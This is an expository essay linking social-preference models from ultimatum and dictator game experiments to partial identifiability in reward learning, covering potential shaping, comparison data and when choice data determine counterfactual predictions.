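In Blount's (1995) *When social outcomes aren't fair*, responders were much less likely to reject an offer that a computer had generated at random than one from a real proposer. Jeffrey Carpenter's dictionary entry *Social Preferences* uses this experiment as its main evidence that payoffs alone do not explain behaviour. Responders still rejected some random offers, and Falk and Fischbacher cite two other experiments in which removing intentions weakened reciprocal behaviour but did not eliminate it.

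The universalisation formula can produce much of the pattern in these results without assuming that people respond to intentions, which is the usual explanation. Take a person with κ = 0.2 and α = 0.4 who would offer an equal split if one were available. When (5, 5) is possible, the copy offers it, so accepting (8, 2) is worth 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 and the person rejects. When (8, 2) is the only possible offer, the copy would have to make it too, and a policy of rejecting would destroy all 10 units in the imagined game. This adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 in favour of accepting, so the person accepts. A random offer has a similar effect, since the copy cannot avoid low offers either.

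The two explanations make different predictions for the game where the alternative is (10, 0). A person who universalises and would choose (8, 2) as proposer should respond as they do when there is no alternative. A responder who compares the offer with what the proposer could have done should be more lenient, because (8, 2) was the kinder choice. The drop in rejections from 18 to 8.9 per cent favours the second explanation, although a difference of nine percentage points is weak evidence.

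Costly punishment can separate reciprocity from both inequity aversion and spite. Carpenter describes public goods experiments in which some people punished free riders even when it cost them more than it cost the free rider, though they did so less often than when punishing cost less. Suppose a player pays 2 units to take 1 from someone who is ahead. The gap grows by 1, so inequity aversion cannot explain the choice, and spite can explain it only if σ exceeds 2.

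Suppose a bystander with 10 units watches a proposer keep 8 and give 2 to a recipient. The bystander already has more than either of them, so taking money from the proposer would increase the inequality that an inequality-averse bystander dislikes. The proposer has not treated the bystander unkindly, so the bystander has nothing to reciprocate. A spiteful bystander would pay to reduce the proposer's payoff if it were cheap enough, but would be equally willing to reduce the recipient's. If bystanders pay to punish only the proposer, they must have some other motive, such as enforcing a norm. Yamagishi and colleagues, whose work Capraro discusses, concluded that some responders reject unfair offers to enforce a norm and others because they enjoy seeing the proposer suffer.

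The table gives one separating situation for each pair of motives. Universalisation again includes a dislike of being behind.

| Pair of motives | Situation | Prediction for the first | Prediction for the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequity aversion and spite | The person is ahead and can lower the other's payoff for free | Leaves it alone | Lowers it |
| Inequity aversion and reciprocity | A random device makes the offer | Rejects as before | Rejects less |
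| Spite and reciprocity | The person is a bystander and can cheaply lower someone's payoff | Lowers it | Does nothing |
| Inequity aversion and universalisation | (8, 2) is the only possible offer | Rejects as before | Rejects less |
| Spite and universalisation | (8, 2) is the only possible offer | Rejects as before | Rejects less |
| Reciprocity and universalisation | The alternative is (10, 0) instead of nothing | Rejects less | No change |

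### Spite and morality in one utility

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that, for any κ below 1, a person rejects some positive offers if and only if α is positive. They conclude that spite drives rejections and moral concerns do not. The proof sets β to zero and assumes that people expect no offer, and no lowest acceptable offer, to exceed half. Intuitively, accepting a tiny offer adds almost nothing to the responder's own payoff but puts the responder almost 10 units behind, so a responder with any dislike of being behind will reject it.

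"Spite" in this paper means a positive α, which includes ordinary inequity aversion, so the theorem does not distinguish between the two. The utility also has no reciprocity term, so if real responders are punishing unkindness, an estimate of α may partly reflect that. A person with a positive α may still accept every offer anyone is likely to make. For example, with α = 0.01, κ = 0 and money valued linearly, the responder accepts everything above about 0.1 units out of 10.

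Morality matters in this model as an amplifier. If money has linear value and the person would offer at least as much as they demand, the lowest acceptable offer out of 10 is

10α / (1 − κ + 2α)

which rises with κ whenever α is positive. A higher κ reduces the weight on the person's own money, so the dislike of being behind counts for relatively more. This also creates a new ambiguity, because the formula depends only on the ratio α/(1 − κ). A person with α = 0.5 and no moral concern demands 2.5 units, and so does a person with α = 0.3 and κ = 0.4. Their rejections would be identical at every offer.

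To separate the parameters, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used data that van Leeuwen and Alger collected from 136 people, mostly students, at Tilburg University. Each person played both roles in six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six small ultimatum games. For 96 of them, the researchers fitted a model with three types, then calculated what each type would do in standard dictator and ultimatum games.

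| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted dictator gift | Lowest acceptable offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

Two types reject some positive offers. One gives 38 per cent as dictator and has positive α and β, which is inequity aversion. The other gives nothing as dictator and has an α almost equal to −β, which is the spite utility. The estimates of β, which the theorem sets to zero, thus distinguish the two motives. However, the generous type's α is uncertain, because its standard error is 0.08 and a conventional 95 per cent interval includes zero.

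Neither type would reject 2 units out of 10. The lowest acceptable offers predicted for each of the 96 people averaged about 3 per cent of the sum, compared with 33 per cent in the experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore describe the exercise as qualitative. They note that about a third of their sample had a negative α, that people behave more generously when they do not know their role, and that the original games allowed only two choices. In those games, 81 per cent of people accepted a split as unequal as 85 to 15.

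The assumed value of money probably matters too. The predictions use a logarithmic function, which makes the first few units worth far more than later ones, so even a small offer is hard to refuse. With a linear function, the spiteful type's α and κ would imply a lowest acceptable offer of about 20 per cent instead of 3 per cent, though refitting the model with that function would also change the estimates.

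Capraro tested whether morality drives behaviour in the ultimatum game. In a preliminary survey, 92 per cent of people asked about proposers said that offering half was morally right, and 72 per cent of those asked about responders said the same of demanding half. In the main experiment, participants also chose between two ways of dividing money among themselves and two other people: 13 cents each, or 15 cents for themselves and 23 and 13 cents for the others. Some saw the equal option labelled "nice", and others saw that label on the option with the larger total. People who care about doing the right thing should follow the label, whereas inequity-averse and spiteful people should choose equality under either label. Capraro compared these choices with behaviour in the ultimatum game, found no causal effect of moral preferences, and attributed high demands to inequity aversion.

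Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite two studies that did find a correlation between moral measures and rejection, one of them co-written by Capraro. The findings may not conflict, because following a label is different from imagining that everyone acts as you do. Capraro's review also mentions an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which people rejected less often when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction". A utility that depends only on payoffs, alternatives or strategies cannot explain this effect of wording.

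### Altruism, envy and guilt

The Fehr-Schmidt utility has no term for wanting the other person to have more. Suppose we add one with weight a on the other person's payoff, and let β be the weight on the gap when the giver is ahead. In a dictator game with a fixed sum, each unit given, up to half, lowers the giver's payoff by 1, raises the other person's by 1, and so narrows the gap by 2. The giver's utility therefore changes by −1 + a + 2β per unit. An altruist with a = 0.6 and β = 0.3 has the same incentive to give as a person with no altruism and β = 0.6, since both gain 0.2 per unit.

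Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) tried to separate such motives in *Inferring Hidden Motives* by varying the total payoff. Participants repeatedly chose between two pairs of payoffs, with each of the four amounts drawn at random from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 526 utility functions, which combined terms for self-interest, altruism, envy (a dislike of being behind) and guilt (a dislike of being ahead) with various non-linear forms. They selected a function with seven parameters after penalising complexity. Most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Guilt was stronger than envy, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt (α ≥ β).

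Random payoffs cannot separate altruism from inequity aversion on their own, however. If all the terms are linear, the altruism term is redundant, because

other = own + max(other − own, 0) − max(own − other, 0)

Adding an altruism term, a·other, to a Fehr-Schmidt utility only changes the weights on its existing terms. For example, a utility with a = 0.2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.28 is exactly 1.2 times a Fehr-Schmidt utility with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Both utilities rank all payoff pairs the same way, and the error rate in the choice model can absorb the factor of 1.2. Stanley and colleagues therefore need some non-linearity to estimate altruism separately. They found that people's sensitivity to others' payoffs and to inequality grew more than proportionally with size. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest had found the opposite for the penalty for being behind in their Dutch sample, so the curvature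 that separates the motives is in dispute.

Recipients in these games make no decisions, so reciprocity cannot influence the choices. If people dislike being behind less than being ahead but often reject low ultimatum offers, this suggests that some rejections are responses to the proposer's conduct. However, when Stanley and colleagues asked participants to predict someone else's choices, their initial predictions implied that envy (the dislike of being behind) would outweigh guilt (the dislike of being ahead).

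### The same preferences with different beliefs

The reverse can also happen, with people who have identical motives behaving differently. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between players with the utility own + a·other. Each player knows their own a but not the other's. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 2. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if a is at least

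(2 − q) / (2 + q)

A player certain of defection therefore needs an a of 1 to cooperate, while a player certain of cooperation needs only 1/3. Someone with a = 0.5 cooperates if q is at least 2/3. Hashidate assumes that a is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 and that everyone knows this. There are then two symmetric equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where essentially nobody does. The game's payoffs and the distribution of altruism are the same in both, and the players' expectations are correct in both.

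The uncooperative equilibrium in this example is unstable. If people expected 10 per cent of others to cooperate, about 14 per cent would do so, and if expectations followed behaviour, cooperation would keep rising. Hashidate also finds that cooperation can collapse when players doubt their own beliefs, even if those beliefs are correct. An observer who sees a player defect, without knowing what the player expected, learns nothing new about a, which is at most 1 for every player.

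## Changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged

A person might reject an offer of 2 units out of 10 out of inequity aversion or spite, but a machine that only has to answer such offers on that person's behalf can reject them without knowing which. Skalse and colleagues define their test for such cases using two functions. They also work out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each type of data, and which of those could alter the policy.

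### A test for harmless ambiguity

Write f(R) for the unlimited data that a person with reward R would produce, and g(R) for the policy that the observer would deploy if R were the true reward. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Rewards that the data cannot separate then always recommend the same policy.

Each function groups together the rewards for which it returns the same result. Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the function's invariance partition. The data narrow the true reward to one group of f, which is the identified set. The test succeeds if every group of f lies inside a single group of g.

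Suppose the proposer can offer 0, 2 or 5 units out of 10, and responders refuse 0, accept 5, and now accept 2 three quarters of the time instead of half. Offering 2 is worth 0.75 × (8 − 6β), or 6 − 4.5β, and offering 5 is worth 5. A proposer who maximises exactly therefore offers 2 if β is below 2/9 and 5 if it is above. These are the two groups of f, except that both offers are equally good when β is exactly 2/9.

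If a machine will make offers in the same game, g groups the values of β in the same way as f, and the test succeeds. If the machine will play the dictator game, g divides the values at 1/2. The group above 2/9 contains values on both sides of 1/2, so the test fails, but only because of proposers who offer 5. Someone who offers 2 must have a β below 2/9, and their best policy as a dictator is to keep everything, whatever the exact value of β. Passing the test guarantees in advance that the data will be sufficient for every possible reward, but one person's data can be sufficient even when the test fails.

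The partitions can also be used to rank sources of data by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other. The observer could then, in principle, work out the second source's data from the first's. For example, if a person's Q-values (the expected values of each action in each state) are too ambiguous for some purpose, so is any policy computed from them. Some sources cannot be ranked because each contains information that the other lacks.

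### Scaling and redistribution

The simplest change that leaves the best policy unchanged is to multiply the reward by a positive constant, R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0. This multiplies every policy's expected total reward by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A less familiar one is redistribution over successor states. A policy chooses an action but not the state that follows, so two rewards are interchangeable if they have the same average for every state and action:

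E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)]

where the average is over the next state S′. A selfish proposer who has offered 2 gets 8 if the responder accepts and 0 if the responder rejects, which averages 6. A reward of 0 for acceptance and 24 for rejection also averages 6. It describes a proposer who hopes the responder will say no, yet it leads to the same offers. The reward for an event that never happens, such as the rejection of an equal split, can be any number at all.

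The Fehr-Schmidt formula rules out a proposer who enjoys having an offer rejected, because it gives both players zero reward when that happens. The proposer's choices in this game could not have ruled out that preference.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another family of harmless changes. Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and let

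R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. The agent receives the discounted potential of each state on entering it and gives the potential back on leaving. Along any path these amounts cancel in pairs. After T steps the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and if the path ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. For the same reason, the value of every action in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best.

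A responder with α = 0.5 who is offered 2 out of 10 values accepting at 2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1 and rejecting at 0. In this example, the state "unfair offer on the table" has a potential of −5, and every other state has a potential of zero.

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unfair offer arrives | 0 | −5γ |
| The responder accepts | −1 | 4 |
| The responder rejects | 0 | 5 |

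The responder still rejects, and still prefers rejection by one unit. Under the original reward, an unfair offer harms the responder only if accepted, whereas under the shaped reward the offer itself hurts and either answer brings relief. Both are believable accounts of how people feel about unfair offers. We cannot tell them apart from the responder's choices in this game, even if the responder can decide whether to play, because the −5γ on arrival cancels the extra 5 one step later.

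If an observer used the shaped values for the two answers but left out the penalty on arrival, unfair offers would appear to yield 4 or 5 units. A machine that could choose its opponents would then choose stingy ones.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes are finite, terminal states, where the game ends, must have zero potential. If "accepted" had a potential of 3, acceptance would be worth 4 + 3γ, which is more than 5 for any γ above 1/3, and the responder would switch to accepting. In a process that ran forever, later shaping rewards would gradually cancel the added 3γ while the agent stayed in that state, but a game that ends has no later rewards to cancel it.

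Shaping can reward individual bad steps without changing which policy is best. In a navigation task from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), one potential rises as the agent approaches its goal and is zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the shaping term adds at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal and 0.5 for a step into lava, which ends the episode. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent succeeds or dies, so the best policy still avoids the lava. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about loops, where each step can add a bonus but no policy can raise its total by going round again.

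Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term may make a suboptimal policy look best. The cancellation requires each step to have γ times the weight of the step before, so the person must discount at the constant rate γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the framework to people who discount in other ways.

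### All the changes that keep the best actions best

When the environment is known and fixed, many more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. A change from R₁ to R₂ is optimality-preserving if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward. The condition allows the observer to choose any new values for the states, and to make bad actions as bad as desired, as long as the same actions attain the maximum.

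Changing β from 0.3 to 0.9 leaves the best policy unchanged for the proposer above. The value of offering 2 falls from 4.65 to 1.95, but offering 5 is still worth 5 and is still the best offer. The change does alter the ranking of other policies. Tossing a coin between offering 0 and offering 5 is worth 2.5 under either reward, which is worse than offering 2 when β = 0.3 but better when β = 0.9. Potential shaping, redistribution and scaling could not produce this change, because they preserve the ranking of all policies.

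Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The full ranking is useful because learning algorithms do not always find the best policy, and when they don't, two rewards that share only the same best policy can lead to different choices.

### What a person's policy determines

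Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to characterise all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The reward that is zero everywhere is always among them, since it makes every policy optimal. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so that any action the person never takes must be worse. Skalse and colleagues show that, under this assumption, an optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving changes. That is enough to find the best policy but usually not to rank the rest.

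The assumption is strong, but the consequences of getting it wrong are mild. A dictator with β = 1/2 is indifferent among all gifts from 0 to 5 and may happen to give 5 every time. An observer who makes the assumption will wrongly conclude that β is above 1/2, but a machine that gives 5 is still doing what is best for this person. An observer who drops the assumption must keep β = 1/2 in the set for everyone who always gives 5. A machine that maximised the reward with β = 1/2 might keep all 10 units, which would be a mistake for someone whose β is 0.9.

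The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes larger errors less often, determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Shaping does not change the policy because it shifts all the values in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between values. Under either reward, the responder in the table rejects e^λ times as often as they accept, where λ is the sharpness of choice. An observer who knows λ can detect scaling, since doubling both values would raise the odds to e^(2λ). An observer who does not know λ cannot detect scaling, but scaling does not affect which policy is best.

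The maximum-entropy model has exactly the same ambiguity. In this model, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, which makes them less likely to rely on plans that one mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

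Reward-learning systems often ask people to compare two courses of events instead of watching them act. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any finite part of one. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 is

exp(λG₂) / (exp(λG₁) + exp(λG₂))

where G is the total discounted reward of each. With λ known and unlimited comparisons of fragments, this model determines the reward of every transition that can occur. To find the reward of a single step, the observer compares that step with an empty fragment, whose total is zero, and divides the log odds by λ.

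If people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the options, which is ordinal information. Noisy answers also contain cardinal information about the distances between options, because people confuse options more often when their values are close. Suppose a proposer compares an accepted offer of 2, worth 8 − 6β, with an accepted offer of 5, worth 5. With λ = 1, a selfish person chooses the unequal split about 20 times as often as the equal one, and a person with β = 0.4 chooses it about 1.8 times as often. Without noise, both would choose the unequal split every time.

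This difference affects the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. The selfish person and the person with β = 0.4 both rank the accepted offer of 2 first, the equal split second and a rejection last, as does everyone with a β below 1/2. In the ultimatum game above, an offer of 5 is certain to produce the equal split, while an offer of 2 has a three-quarters chance of being accepted. The equal split is worth 5 to both people, but the offer of 2 has an expected reward of 6 for the selfish person and 4.2 for the person with β = 0.4, so their best offers are 2 and 5 respectively. A machine therefore could not work out what to offer from comparisons of these outcomes, even if they were unlimited and noiseless.

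*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves the general result with an example of the same kind. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a positive reward or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the positive reward is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9, but a person ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

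Noiseless answers are enough if the questions involve chance. Suppose the proposer chooses between a certain equal split and a gamble that gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2 with probability p, and gives both players nothing otherwise. At p = 0.75, the choice shows whether β is above or below 2/9, which is the information the machine needs. Varying p would locate any β below 1/2. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over complete trajectories determine the reward up to scaling, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

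People may also judge the decision rather than its outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes a model in which people compare fragments by regret, which is how far each action fell short of the best one available. Under this model, a low offer that was refused counts as no worse than one that was accepted, because the decision was the same. Such comparisons always determine the best policy, with or without noise. Whether people compare this way probably depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

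The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on which fragments people compare. If all the fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any of the answers. The constant doesn't change the best policy either if all games last equally long, but if a player can end the game early, a large enough constant makes it worthwhile to prolong the bargaining just to collect more reward. Comparing fragments of different lengths would reveal the constant.

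It also depends on the form of the noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison as

log odds = default + attention × difference in reward

where the default covers habits such as preferring the option on the left. Odds close to even can then mean that two options are nearly equal in value, or that they differ in a way people tend to overlook. If attention is the same in every comparison and there are no defaults, the frequencies still reveal the rewards up to scale. If attention varies in unknown ways, any rewards that put each pair in the right order can fit the data, and noisy comparisons lose their cardinal information. With unknown defaults as well, any rewards fit.

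For each kind of data, the table shows what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data and a correct model of choice. It also shows whether such data would determine the best policy and the ranking of all policies in the same environment.

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | Best policy | Full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Settled | Settled |
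| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Settled | Settled |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution | Settled | Settled |
| Optimal policy that includes every best action | All optimality-preserving changes | Settled | Usually open |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Sometimes open | Sometimes open |

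### Learning and deploying in one environment

Most of these sources determine the best policy, so the ambiguity of the reward is usually harmless when the transition function and the discount rate are the same in deployment as in the data. Even a slight change to either removes this guarantee.

The test shows whether ambiguity can do harm, but not how much. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the loss of performance in the intended application. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards by their effects on policies. Ordinary numerical distance would be misleading because a reward R and its multiple 100R are far apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.01R and −0.01R are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove shaping, redistribution and scale before measuring.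 A small distance then guarantees that a machine that follows one reward when the other is true will lose little, and a large distance means it could lose a lot. Rewards that share a Boltzmann-rational policy are always at distance zero, but rewards that share their optimal policies can be far apart.

All these results about policies assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. In practice, observers see only what people do in the states they reach. A person who makes Boltzmann errors eventually tries every action, so unlimited data cover every state reachable in that environment. The rewards of unreachable transitions remain unknown, but no policy will collect them.

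Data from a person who never makes mistakes have larger gaps. Suppose a proposer whose offer of 2 is refused can make a second offer. Someone who always starts with 5 never reaches the second round, so the data don't show what they would do there. Their first offer still limits how much the second round can be worth to them. If β is 0.3, offering 2 is worth 4.65 plus a quarter of the value of the second round. The second round must therefore be worth less than 1.4, or the person would have started with 2. An observer who does not assume the same utility function for both rounds learns nothing else about the second round.

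A machine that copies the best policy will also start with 5, so it will not reach the second round either. But if it offers 2 by mistake and the responder refuses, the data will contain no second-round offer for it to copy.

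## Which changes of setting keep the policy the same

Ambiguity about a reward is usually harmless while the machine stays in the setting that produced the data. But most uses of a learned reward involve some change, such as a different price for generosity, a new set of options or other people who behave differently. The candidate rewards may then lead to different policies.

### A change in the price of giving

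A giver holds 10 units and gives away g of them, and the recipient gets mg. The giver is ahead as long as 10 − g is more than mg. In that range, the giver's Fehr-Schmidt utility is

10 − g − β(10 − g − mg) = 10(1 − β) + g(β(1 + m) − 1)

Each unit given costs the giver 1 and narrows the gap by 1 + m, so it changes the giver's utility by β(1 + m) − 1. The giver therefore keeps everything if β is below 1/(1 + m), and gives until the payoffs are equal, at g = 10/(1 + m), if β is above it. Giving more than that would cost money and also put the giver behind.

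The table follows two people who both faced m = 1 first. One kept everything, so their β is in the range from 0 up to 1/2. The other gave 5, so their β is between 1/2 and 1. (This leaves aside people who are exactly indifferent.)

| m | Threshold for β | Payoffs if the giver gives | Best policy for the person who kept 10 | Best policy for the person who gave 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | (3.33, 3.33) | Keep | Depends on β |
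| 1 | 1/2 | (5, 5) | Keep | Give |
| 3 | 1/4 | (7.5, 7.5) | Depends on β | Give |

For the person who kept 10, keeping is the best policy under every candidate reward for any m up to 1, because giving is then no cheaper than when they declined to give. At m = 3, the best policy is to keep 10 if β is below 1/4, and to give 2.5 and end with (7.5, 7.5) if β is above 1/4. The data don't show which side of 1/4 β is on, so the machine needs a rule for choosing between the two policies.

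The disagreement grows gradually with m. At m = 1.1, giving is better only if β is above 0.476, and a machine that kept everything would lower this person's utility by at most 0.24 units. At m = 3, the same mistake could lower it by up to 2.5 units.

Candidate rewards can also agree on a policy that the person has never followed. The proposer's choice to offer 2 units out of 10 when responders accept that offer three quarters of the time implies a β below 2/9. If the acceptance rate falls to one half, offering 2 is worth at most 4 under any such β, while offering 5 is still worth 5, so switching to 5 is better under every candidate.

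### Two rewards behind one habit

Noisy choices would narrow the ranges for β, but some predictions stay open even when the observer knows every choice probability.

Suppose a person decides in each round whether to keep 10 units or share them equally with a partner who remembers only the last round. Someone who shared last time is in good standing. At least two rewards could explain why this person usually shares:

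- Under a fairness reward, keeping is worth 10 and sharing is worth 11, made up of 5 units of money and 6 of satisfaction.
- Under a reputation reward, the person cares about money and also gets 6.67 in every round that begins in good standing. With a discount rate of 0.9, good standing in the next round is worth 6 today, so sharing is worth 5 + 6 = 11 and keeping is worth 10.

The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of −6.67 on good standing. Sharing is better by exactly 1 under both rewards, whatever the person's current standing, so even the pattern of errors would be the same.

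Suppose the partner starts to forget. If sharing no longer affects the person's standing at all, sharing still gains 1 under the fairness reward but loses 5 under the reputation reward. The two rewards lead to different choices once the partner forgets more than one time in six. By contrast, a penalty of 2 units of reward for sharing would turn the gain of 1 into a loss of 1 under both rewards.

### The condition for a safe prediction

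Econometricians call a prediction about a changed setting a counterfactual. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) proved a theorem that gives the conditions under which choice data determine a counterfactual. Their model covers people who repeatedly choose among a few actions, with some noise, and whose choices can affect later states.

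For two actions, the derivation is short. List the rewards of sharing in each state as a vector r_S and the rewards of keeping as r_K. Let F_S and F_K be the matrices of transition probabilities after each action, and let V be the vector of state values. With Boltzmann noise and λ = 1, the log probability of an action is its value minus the value of the state:

ln p_a = r_a + γF_a V − V

Rearranged, this is

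r_a = (I − γF_a)V + ln p_a

where I is the identity matrix. The equation holds for both actions. Solving it for V in the case of keeping, and substituting the result into the equation for sharing, gives

r_S = A r_K + b(p)

with A = (I − γF_S)(I − γF_K)⁻¹ and b(p) = ln p_S − A ln p_K.

The observer can compute A and b(p) from the transitions, the discount rate and the choice probabilities, but nothing restricts r_K. For any rewards of keeping the observer chooses, the equation gives rewards of sharing that fit the data perfectly. Keeping is the reference action here, but sharing would work equally well.

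Now change the setting. Let the new rewards be H_S r_S + g_S for sharing and H_K r_K + g_K for keeping. The matrices H rescale or mix the old rewards, and the vectors g add fixed amounts. New transitions may also turn A into Ã. The new choice probabilities, p̃, satisfy an equation of the same form:

H_S r_S + g_S = Ã(H_K r_K + g_K) + b̃(p̃)

Replacing r_S with A r_K + b(p) and collecting terms gives

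b̃(p̃) = (H_S A − Ã H_K) r_K + known terms

Each value of the left side corresponds to exactly one set of choice probabilities. The data therefore determine the new behaviour if and only if the unknown r_K drops out, which requires

H_S A = Ã H_K

The full theorem covers any number of actions and almost any change to the rewards, transitions, discount rate or menu. In every case, the data determine the new behaviour if and only if that behaviour does not depend on the rewards of the reference action. For changes of the form above, an observer can check this condition without estimating any rewards, because A and Ã come from the transitions and the matrices H describe the change.

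The data determine how much more total discounted reward comes from always sharing than from always keeping. In the example, the difference is 10 under both the fairness reward and the reputation reward. A prediction based on this difference is safe unless it also depends on the level of either total.

### Safe changes in fairness settings

Adding fixed amounts to the rewards is safe, because it leaves both H matrices equal to I and does not affect A. But the observer must know the amounts in units of reward, and in a fairness game money is not the same as reward. If an experimenter pays a dictator 1 unit for splitting 10 equally, the dictator ends up ahead by 1, so their Fehr-Schmidt utility rises by only 1 − β, and the observer does not know β. Paying both players 1 unit does not change the gap between them, so the dictator's utility rises by exactly 1 for every α and β.

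Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also keeps the policy the same. Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, raising the giver's endowment from 10 to 100 multiplies every utility by 10 and leaves the threshold for β unchanged. Real preferences may not scale this way, since the French responders described earlier accepted a smaller share when the stakes rose fiftyfold.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only linear changes to rewards that are safe whatever the transitions are adding fixed amounts and rescaling all rewards by the same factor, apart from adding the same constant to every reward.

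Removing an action is safe if the other actions keep their rewards and transitions. Suppose a proposer offers 0, 2 and 5 with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. If the experimenter removes the offer of 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that the proposer will offer 5 with probability 6/7. This assumes that responders react to an offer in the same way whatever else the proposer could have offered, but many did not in the small ultimatum games of Falk and colleagues. Removing an offer can therefore change how responders react to the remaining offers, which changes the proposer's transitions.

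Adding an action is usually unsafe, because nobody has observed its reward. It is safe when the new action's reward and transitions are suitable averages of those of existing actions. For example, if a dictator could previously give only 0 or 5, the Fehr-Schmidt utility of giving 3 is 7 − 4β, which is 0.4 times the utility of giving 0 plus 0.6 times the utility of giving 5. The utility of giving 8 is not such an average, because the dictator would end up with less than the recipient, and the utility would then depend on α.

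### Unsafe changes in fairness settings

Changing rewards by different proportions is generally unsafe, because the size of a percentage change depends on where zero is. A person who values sharing at 11 and keeping at 10 makes the same choices as one who values them at 1 and 0. If the reward for sharing falls by a tenth, sharing is worth 9.9 to the first person, who should switch to keeping, and 0.9 to the second, who should still share.

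A change in the transfer multiplier m is similar. When m rises from 1 to 3, the fairness benefit of each unit given doubles from 2β to 4β, but the giver still loses 1. An observer who knows only that 2β is less than 1 cannot tell whether 4β is also less than 1.

Researchers also sometimes ask how one group would behave with another group's preferences. Suppose they give French responders the Romanians' reward for rejecting an offer but leave the French reward for accepting it unchanged. Choices in each country reveal only the difference between that country's rewards for accepting and rejecting, so they don't determine how the Romanian reward for rejecting compares with the French reward for accepting. The Fehr-Schmidt formula hides this problem because it sets the reward for rejection to zero for everyone. Replacing all the French rewards with the Romanian ones is safe if both groups face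 the same transitions, but the prediction is then only that the French would behave like the Romanians.

When only the transitions change, keeping the policy the same requires A = Ã, which rarely holds when choices affect later states. Examples include the forgetful partner and a move from repeated dealings with neighbours to one-off dealings with strangers.

The 2021 paper simulates a firm to show how wrong an unsafe prediction can be. In each period, the firm decides whether to be in a market. It pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 while it operates, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Researchers cannot identify all three numbers from the firm's choices, so they usually set one to zero. The table shows how often the firm enters when demand is low, with no subsidy and with two subsidies that are identical at the true entry cost.

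| Assumption used to fit the data | No subsidy | Entry cost cut by 0.9 | Entry cost cut by 10 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value is zero | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost is zero | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

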